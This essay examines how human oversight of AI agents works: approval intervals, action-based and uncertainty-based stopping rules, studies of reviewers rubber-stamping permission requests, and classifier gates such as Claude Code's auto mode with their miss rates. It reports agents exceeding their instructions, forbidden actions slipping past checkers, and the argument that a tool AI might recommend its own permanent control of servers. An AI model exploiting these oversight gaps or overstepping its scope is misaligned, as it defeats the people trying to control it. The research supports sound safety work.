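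A written charter sets out the meetings of a trial's data monitoring committee, the data it will see and the recommendations it may make. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) advises the committee to agree to the charter before any interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Usually only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see how the treatments compare. If the people running the trial knew this, they might treat patients differently or change the analysis to suit the results.

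The committee most often recommends continuing as planned. It may also recommend changes that the protocol planned for, such as enrolling more patients or dropping a dose. It should not redesign the trial after seeing the comparison, except for safety reasons, when it may recommend lowering the dose or excluding patients who face a particular risk. It usually needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

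Sponsors can still change a plan partway through. PANDA's *Group Sequential Design (GSD)*, part of an online guide to adaptive trials, describes a trial with one interim analysis at 150 patients. After 198 patients had enrolled, the sponsor reduced the number for the final analysis from 300 to 210. The FDA discourages unplanned changes that interim results may have influenced, unless the sponsor discusses them with the agency first.

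| | GPT-5's laboratory | Group-sequential trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides after each round | GPT-5 designs the next mixtures, software checks them, and staff decide on materials and tools | The committee recommends and the sponsor decides |
| What people fix beforehand | The goal, plate layout, permitted reagents and volumes, and robot protocols | The treatments, main outcome, maximum number of patients, analysis schedule and stopping rule |
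| What a round may change | Any mixture within the limits, and the limits themselves if staff agree | Whether the trial continues, plus planned adaptations and safety changes |

Both arrangements use few rounds, but they allow very different amounts of freedom. After each round, GPT-5 could choose thousands of new mixtures, while the committee usually chooses only whether to stop or continue. The laboratory could allow this freedom because a bad mixture wasted only materials, and staff could retest the most promising mixtures. In a trial, a bad choice can harm patients, and changing the question after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely.

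The payments program could use both arrangements. A developer could set limits and let the agent choose hundreds of experiments per round on a copy of the program. Before applying a new repair strategy to every live order, the developer could approve a trial on a small share of them. The trial would have a fixed schedule of analyses and require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare success. Someone other than the agent would compare the results and decide whether the trial continues.

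## Choosing when the system stops for approval

An agent repairing a payments program could stop to report every 50 steps, much as a clinical trial stops for analysis at points set in its protocol. It could also stop before particular actions, such as issuing a refund, or whenever it is unsure what to do.

| Rule | What someone has to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every k steps | The agent's error rate and the cost of a review | It interrupts sound work, and the agent can do permanent damage between reviews |
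| Stop before certain kinds of action | Which actions are harmful or hard to undo | A harmful action can look routine, and the agent can spend hundreds of reversible steps on the wrong fault |
| Stop when surprised or uncertain | How likely the agent is to be wrong | Confident mistakes go through, and a badly set threshold produces constant questions |

### The best fixed interval

Suppose the agent makes an error with probability p at each step, and an error spoils all the work after it. A reviewer checks the work every k steps, and each review takes as long as c steps. If the reviewer finds an error, the agent returns to the last approved state and redoes all k steps.

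A batch is free of errors with probability (1 − p)^k, so the agent needs 1/(1 − p)^k attempts on average to get it approved. Each attempt costs k + c, which makes the cost per approved step

(k + c) / (k(1 − p)^k).

For small p, this is roughly 1 + c/k + pk. The 1 is the work itself, c/k is each step's share of the review, and pk is the expected rework. Longer batches reduce the second term and increase the third. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

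k = √(c/p).

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact minimum as k = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − p).

For example, if a step costs 10 cents in computing and a review takes two minutes of a developer's time at $90 an hour, c = 30. With p = 0.001, the approximation gives 173 steps and the exact formula 159. With p = 0.0001, they give 548 and 533.

| Steps between reviews | Cost per approved step, p = 0.001 | Cost per approved step, p = 0.0001 |
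|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 4.04 | 4.00 |
| 50 | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| 159 | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| 533 | 1.80 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 2.80 | 1.14 |

An agent that is ten times as reliable should therefore work only about three times as long between reviews. The developer needs only a rough estimate of the error rate, because the cost changes slowly near its minimum. With p = 0.001, halving or doubling the best interval raises the cost from 1.39 to about 1.5.

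The number of reviews needed is proportional to the length of the task. A task of 2,000 steps needs about 13 reviews at the higher error rate and 4 at the lower one, and a task of 20,000 steps needs ten times as many. In the bandit with stable options, about log log T rounds were enough because what the player learned early stayed true. Here the agent can make a new error at any step, so earlier reviews can't show whether the latest batch contains errors.

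The formula assumes that reviews catch every error. If a reviewer misses one, the agent builds on it, and returning to the last approved state no longer removes it.

It also assumes that the agent can undo every step. The agent can restore an old version of a file, but it may not be able to recover a refund sent to the wrong customer. Actions that it may not be able to undo need approval beforehand, whatever the interval.

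The third assumption is that a review takes the same effort however long the batch is, but a developer would take longer to read 159 steps than 10. If reading each step takes as much effort as carrying it out, in addition to the fixed 30 units per review, the best interval falls to about 115 steps. If review effort is entirely proportional to the number of steps, the best interval is a single step, because longer batches no longer reduce the total effort of reviewing.

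Finally, errors must be independent. An agent that has misunderstood the fault may repeat the same mistake every time it redoes the batch.

### The checkpoint law on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues call their result a checkpoint law, after a similar square-root rule that J. W. Young found for saving the state of long computations. They tested it on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations. In each calculation, the model had to multiply a number by a constant, add another constant and keep the last 16 digits. It got about 4.9% of the calculations wrong, and without checks it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly.

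In the first test, a program checked the work perfectly, and Zhao and colleagues counted each check as a set number of steps. When a check counted as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the total was lowest when checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the law had predicted. With each check counted as 1 step and done every 4 steps, the predicted total for a chain was 24.4 steps and the measured total was 24.2.

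The second test used the law to choose a policy, then ran that policy on 100 new chains. Each check now counted as 0.874 steps, and the target was a failure rate of at most 10%. The chosen policy was to check every four steps, which proved to have the lowest total step count of any policy that met the target. One chain failed, and the average total was 25.2 steps, exactly as predicted.

These tests suited the law unusually well. A program combined each group of calculations into a single formula for checking without extra work, a shortcut few real tasks offer. Wrong numbers were also easy to discard. However, the law's predictions held even though the error rate varied sharply from one number to another, which violated one of its assumptions.

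Zhao and colleagues also calculated what happens when checks are unreliable. Suppose the agent makes errors in 5% of steps, and each check passes 20% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of correct ones. With one check per step, 1.2% of accepted steps are wrong. If a step must pass two checks, this falls to 0.26%, and the average number of attempts per step rises from 1.16 to 1.30. The calculation assumes the two checks make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if the same model runs both.

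### Stopping before irreversible actions

A rule based on the type of action doesn't need an error rate, but someone has to classify the actions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and edit files. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before any action labeled always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and carries out those labeled never irreversible, such as scrolling, without asking. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether the user needs to approve.

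The middle group is difficult because a click can open a menu or place an order. In a study with 12 users, participants wanted to approve payments, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Two others preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. Three found it excessive to have to approve plan changes they had requested themselves.

Classifying actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. An agent could make a hundred small configuration changes, each easy to reverse, and leave the payments program in a state that nobody understands. Stopping for approval at a fixed interval would limit how many changes build up before a review, so the two rules work better together.

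Magentic-UI also asks for approval whenever it makes a new plan, which Feng and colleagues' approver role does not require.

### Stopping when the agent is unsure

The household agents that stopped when an observation contradicted a prediction could react only after an action had gone wrong. An agent that can estimate its own chance of error could ask before acting.

*CAPTURE* (2026) derives a threshold for choosing between two possibilities. Let e be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, ε the probability that the person's answer is wrong, and κ the cost of asking as a fraction of the loss from a mistake. Acting on the guess loses e on average, and asking loses κ + ε. The agent should therefore ask when

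e > κ + ε.

If asking a question does 5% as much harm as a mistake (κ = 0.05) and the developer is wrong 10% of the time (ε = 0.10), the agent should ask whenever its own chance of error exceeds 15%. As the stakes rise, κ shrinks towards zero but ε does not, so even for a very serious decision, asking is pointless if the agent is more reliable than the developer and will simply follow the answer.

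The rule requires the agent to estimate e, and current measures of uncertainty are unreliable in long tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked these measures through long research tasks and found that early uncertainty did not predict failure. Letting the agent finish and then retrying if its final confidence was low worked better than intervening partway through. But retrying at the end may be too late if the agent can damage a live system before it finishes.

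*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), which evaluates 14 measures of uncertainty, points out that accurately predicting failure does not by itself make an intervention effective. A developer may have no better idea than the agent, or the interruption may disrupt a plan that would have worked.

A cautious system can also ask too many questions. Some robots keep a set of options large enough to include the right one with a chosen probability, and ask for help when the set does not identify a single option. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) explains that these sets can grow too large to be informative, which makes the robot ask too often. It proposes having the model first list what the user might want, then judge each option under each possibility.

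It also helps to separate uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about the action, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts agents to rate each one. If a developer writes "fix the refunds" when two kinds of refund are failing, only the developer can say which one they meant. But if the agent doesn't know which file contains the fault, it can run more tests without interrupting anyone.

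### Magentic-UI with a simulated user

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much occasional help improves results on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and running code. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and a language model without tools played the user. It commented on the plan before work began, answered requests for help, and supplied a final answer if the agents had none. The agents had instructions to try everything else before asking for help.

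| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks with a request for help | Requests in each such task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None | None |
| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o with a human-written plan for solving each task | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

Counting only the agents' requests understates how much effort the help took. With the stronger model, the agents asked for help in only seven tasks but answered about 20 more questions correctly than they did alone, so most of the improvement must have come from comments on the plan, from fallback answers or from chance. The better-informed user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, more often than the agents asked it for help.

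The experiment did not separate these kinds of help, so it provides little evidence on whether the agents asked at the right moments. Mozannar and colleagues note that no clear signal shows when an interruption is worthwhile, so they wrote the instructions for asking by informal trial and error. The better-informed user also sometimes gave away the answer, although careful instructions kept this to about 6% of tasks.

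### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of permanent mistakes with two unlabelled actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by experiment can't tell them apart until it has tried one, and then it can't go back. It needs a mentor who can show it what they would do.

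An agent that can ask a mentor for help may still be unsafe if it can ask only a limited number of questions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the number of steps it takes, even if the mentor would never cause one.

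Suppose there are 10,000 unrelated types of situation. In each type, one of two actions is safe and the other has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 90% of the types, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 80,000.

The agent can do much better under three main assumptions:

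- The mentor follows a rule from a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn from examples.
- An action that the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations.
- The agent can measure exactly how similar its present situation is to those it has asked about.

The agent gives each candidate rule a weight and lowers the weight of rules that disagree with the mentor's answers. It picks a rule according to these weights and follows it if the mentor chose the same action in a sufficiently similar case. Otherwise, it asks for help. It also asks at random times to keep the weights accurate. The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's choices, and the similarity test limits the harm from each departure.

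In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that such an agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Over T steps, both the reward it loses relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks are at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Both grow more slowly than T, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. The table applies the formula to a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

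| Features, n | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |

The agent needs this many questions because it must ask about each unfamiliar region before acting in it, and the number of regions grows rapidly with the number of features. The last column also gives the order of the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run, compared with the mentor's. With ten features, the agent would ask about half the time, and the guarantee would still be almost worthless.

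Plaut and colleagues suggest that data collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions. Their proof requires the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which they acknowledge is a major unsolved problem. The guarantee compares the agent only with its mentor, so the guarantee would be meaningless if the mentor were careless.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead has the agent hand control to a mentor when the value it predicts falls to −1 or below. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has much to lose and little to gain from trying anything new.

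The mentor also takes over at random so the agent can learn from the mentor's behaviour. This exploration takes on the order of T^(2/3) log T of the T steps, so its share shrinks as T grows. The expected number of handovers for safety stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs. With these handovers, and if L is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause a catastrophe that a short computer program could recognise.

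However, the limit on safety handovers can be enormous. It grows in proportion to L, which has to double for every extra bit in the program that describes the catastrophe. For a 40-bit program, L would have to be on the order of a trillion. Ebtekar and Cohen add that no computer can run the agent exactly, and that the agent avoids beneficial as well as harmful novelty and might build a successor without the same restraint.

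If no mentor is available, an agent could decline to act in unfamiliar situations, an approach that *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) develops for bandit problems. All these guarantees require the agent's assumptions about the world to be at least roughly right. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes limiting regret as an open problem when some mistakes are permanent and the agent may never have considered the true environment.

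### The cost of waiting

Each approval also takes time. If a person takes time D to reply, M approvals add M × D to the task. The table assumes that each step takes 10 seconds, so 2,000 steps take 5.6 hours without approvals. It shows the total time, excluding rework, with 4 or 13 approvals (the numbers from the interval formula) and with an approval for every step.

| Approvals, M | Reply in 1 minute | Reply in 30 minutes | Reply in 4 hours |
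|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 hours | 7.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 13 | 5.8 hours | 12 hours | 58 hours |
| 2,000 | 39 hours | 1,006 hours | 8,006 hours |

An agent that stops for 13 approvals is hardly slower than one that stops for 4 when replies are quick, but both spend most of their time waiting when each reply takes four hours.

A developer who mainly wants the work finished soon can set c in the interval formula to the number of steps the system could have taken during the delay. A 30-minute delay equals 180 steps, which raises the best interval at p = 0.001 from 159 steps to about 344. A four-hour delay raises it to about 679. However long the delay, the interval should not exceed about 1/p, or 1,000 steps, because beyond that point more than 60% of batches would contain an error.

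Delay also affects whether the agent should confirm an answer. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a robot asks a person to choose between two goals and can ask again before acting. If the answers disagree, it starts over. Suppose each answer is wrong 10% of the time and each question reduces the value of the outcome by 1%. Asking twice is then best and keeps 96% of the value, compared with 89% for asking once. If each question reduced the value by 10%, asking once would be better.

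The agent can keep working on a copy of the payments program while it waits for approval. With p = 0.001 and a review every 159 steps, about 85% of reviews find no error, so the agent would have to discard its extra work only about 15% of the time. People can also work on something else in the meantime. Several of Magentic-UI's users wanted to run tasks in the background, and two preferred to answer several questions in one interruption.

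## What human reviewers do with approval requests

Human reviewers approve most requests and miss many faults, even when looking for them, whereas the formula for spacing reviews assumes that they catch every error. The evidence comes from usage records and from experiments in which researchers planted faults and counted how many the participants caught.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every file change and command unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used it between late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. They also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's Claude models, but could not link these actions into sessions. To protect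 privacy, they had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

The study measures autonomy by the length of a turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. One turn can contain many rounds. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. The length of these longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic infers that the growth came partly from users granting more freedom, not only from better models. Their length fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

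New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

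Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to ask for approval or confirmation in 11%. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

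These figures don't show how many errors people caught. An interruption rate of 9% could mean that experienced users watch closely, or that they set harder tasks that go wrong more often. The rate also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the success rate might have risen further if staff had kept intervening as often, so the decline doesn't show that those interventions were unnecessary.

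### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is the original source of the widely repeated figure that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Neither rate proves that people are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them. Judging how careful people are requires knowing how often they approve requests they should refuse.

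Anthropic tested how people respond to a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

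The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful with a live payments program. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly due to people who click quickly, since they see more requests and so make up more of the group still working after 50. And Anthropic sells the automatic alternative that it compared with these testers. Even so, approval at every step would be a weak safeguard if the refusal rate were 5%.

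Several things lead reviewers to approve requests without much thought. Refusing a harmless command delays the work immediately, while the effects of approving a dangerous one usually aren't visible until later. After dozens of harmless requests, reviewers also expect the next one to be harmless. Software practitioners who approve repeatedly may be tired, acting out of habit or under pressure to deliver, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against mistaking their approvals for growing trust.

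Many requests also give people too little information to judge them. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

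Some people respond by turning the requests off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may read plans more carefully, but the difference could also arise because a plan contains more to object to. If users objected to each action 3% of the time, and rejected a plan whenever they objected to any of its actions, they would reject about 39% of plans with 16 actions. Users also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how many faulty plans they approve.

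### A classifier in the person's place

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automatic check. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in this mode unless the user or an administrator chose another. As Anthropic described the system before that change, each action goes through up to three stages:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
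2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first one blocked.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of actions, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

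Auto mode has almost no effect on the number of rounds, because the classifier checks whether an action is permitted, not whether the plan is good.

How often the classifier misses a forbidden action depends mainly on how clearly the user has said what is forbidden. The hardest tests use operations tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting services, and requests that don't state the limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of this kind, and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest.

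| Test of auto mode | Forbidden or dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Same sample |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: unstated limits, April 2026 | 81% | 32% of those checked |
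| Yang and colleagues: unstated limits, November 2026 | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |

Part of the 81% came from the second stage. More than a third of the actions that changed anything were edits to project files, which the classifier never checked. It missed 70% of the actions it did check. The 54% figure is imprecise, because when the classifier was tested three times on the same 24 actions, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. In the same tests, the checkers in two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code, missed 93% and 80%.

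Yang and colleagues traced most of the misses to missing information. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the results the agent had seen. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say that other people's files were off limits. Replacing the checker with a stronger model did not reliably help. Adding one sentence on the permitted scope, such as whose files the agent may delete and in which part of the system, cut the miss rate on those 132 actions from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checker also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

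A developer who asks an agent to "clear the stuck refunds" may know that refunds above a certain amount need a manager's signature, but a classifier can't enforce that rule until the developer states it. The developer can do that in one sentence at the start, whereas a developer who approves each refund has to remember the rule every time.

Auto mode does better than people when the danger is plain from the command. It blocked 89% of the planted commands, while the testers approved most of them. Commenting on this result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation does not make people safe, but points to the 11% that auto mode missed and asks for more independent evidence on hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

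Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work could explain some of the difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

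### Judging an action by what led to it

A request can look harmless but be the last step in something the user has forbidden. Suppose a developer tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from the payments program. The agent copies individual orders into report.csv and asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much people need to see to catch requests that break the user's instructions. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the instructions.

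| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

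More information improved decisions but took longer to read. Stating the combined effect appeared to help further, though the evidence is weak. The adjusted estimate was a reduction in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

This experiment also comes closest to testing whether longer workflows make reviewers approve more unsafe requests. When shown the log, people approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests at the end of 12-step workflows and 19 of 60 after shorter ones. When shown the combined effect, they approved 13 and 16, respectively. Longer workflows therefore didn't noticeably increase unsafe approvals, but a coding agent can take far more than 12 steps between reviews, and the short and long workflows involved different tasks.

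### Checking finished work

Reviewers of finished work get fewer requests and can judge the result directly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

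Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. They probably spent some of that extra time fixing the defect after they had found it.

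A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one whose checks had failed, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The second sample is small, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

Reviewing an agent's research has similar problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants supervised the agent as it calculated how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and guessed it. Three participants noticed the guess,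 but none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared three types of summary for finished tasks. Reviewers recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The summaries covered different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But reviewers who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had seemed reasonable. A person who approves an agent's plan could make the same mistake, because an agent can make errors in carrying out a sensible plan.

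In the third study, reviewers had about five minutes per task and could search the web. A new display linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence in the agent's record. Overall accuracy was 77% with this display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to be meaningful with 12 people. Judging from the detailed averages, reviewers caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new one helped them catch errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

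### Fewer requests, each covering more

Suppose a developer has two hours to supervise a 2,000-step repair. Approving each step separately leaves 3.6 seconds per step. The volunteers who saw only a short description took 16 seconds and still approved most unsafe requests. Grouping the steps into 13 reviews gives the developer about nine minutes per review, but each review covers about 154 steps, so there are still only 3.6 seconds per step. Batching reduces the attention needed only if the developer can judge a batch without reading all of it, for example from a short plan, a set of test results or a reliable account of its effects.

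People who receive fewer requests do not necessarily use the extra time well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying airport lounge access, went beyond what the user had asked for.

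| Arrangement | Requests per person | Excess actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model approves some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

With the model's help, people spent about 12 seconds per request instead of 8 but blocked no more of the excess actions. All seven excess actions were among the ten requests they saw, so the longer time may reflect harder decisions. People who set their own rules mostly chose to have the assistant ask, then approved 67% of the excess actions it asked about. A session of 18 actions is too short to produce the fatigue that Anthropic's testers showed after 50 requests, so the benefit of asking less often could be larger over a working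 day. The comparison with the group that set its own rules is not fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants for that group alone.

Evidence on larger batches comes mainly from code review. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), larger code changes made AI reviewers less likely to find a bug (odds ratio 0.59). For human reviewers, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research showing that unrelated changes in one request make bugs harder to find. It also cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that were then approved. A developer could therefore make a large batch easier to review by keeping it to one purpose.

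Faults missed in review do not necessarily lead to more repairs later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output. Within a week of submitting an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were mostly just busier. The researchers could not check whether a fix concerned the same code, and counts of fixes leave out faults that nobody has found yet.

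None of these experiments compared how many faults people caught when the same agent's work came in batches of different sizes. None planted faults in a plan before the agent carried it out, which is the case that matters most for an agent with only a few approved rounds. The sessions were also short, so it is unknown whether someone who approves four plans a day would still read them carefully after several months. A developer could find out by occasionally planting a known fault in a plan, with a safeguard that stops the agent from acting on it, and comparing how often reviewers catch the faults in 50-step and 150-step plans.

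## Whether limited autonomy is safer and can compete

The case for letting an AI system change course only in batches that a person approves has four premises:

1. An agent outperforms a fixed plan mainly because it adapts to results.
2. A few rounds keep most of the benefit of adapting.
3. A person can judge a batch well enough to reject the bad ones.
4. Fewer unapproved changes of course mean less risk.

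If all four claims are true, a developer who limits the agent repairing the payments program to four approved plans gets most of the benefit of a fully autonomous agent at lower risk. It would still be unclear whether companies that accept such limits can compete with companies that don't.

### Tool AI

An earlier proposal would have removed the system's power to act altogether. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, which studied how to make powerful AI agents safe. One objection, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints in full, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve a goal, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it and its likely consequences to a person, who decides what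 to do.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, ask for another or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from such a program, because its instructions don't include getting users to follow its advice.

A person who follows a tool's advice, reports the result and asks again is running a closed loop with an approval at every step. Batched approval gives the machine more freedom, since it carries out several steps after each approval. Karnofsky expected tools to gain freedom gradually. A tool that needed more data would at first explain what it would collect and why. Its designers could later drop human reviews, one area at a time, once the steps under review clearly worked as intended.

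Critics doubted that calling a system a tool made it safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, described the proposal in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* as a planning oracle that does not modify itself. Such a system still searches for effective plans. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan may be to use the AI itself, since it may be its owner's most capable resource. A tool asked how to keep the payments program running could recommend that the developer give it permanent control of the servers.

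The developer can refuse a plan only if they understand what it involves. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* argued that most of the benefit of a very capable system would come from complicated plans that people follow without really understanding. Those are also the plans people are least able to check.

### What agency adds besides adaptation

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the best-known argument that agents will displace tools. The argument is partly economic. Drivers want directions only so they can get somewhere, and a self-driving car takes them there without the work of driving.

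Saving the developer the work of making edits has little to do with adaptation, since an agent that carries out a fixed list of 200 edits already does this. This benefit therefore counts against the first premise. It does not weaken the case for batched approval, because the agent does the work whether it has four rounds or 200, so the retained share excludes it.

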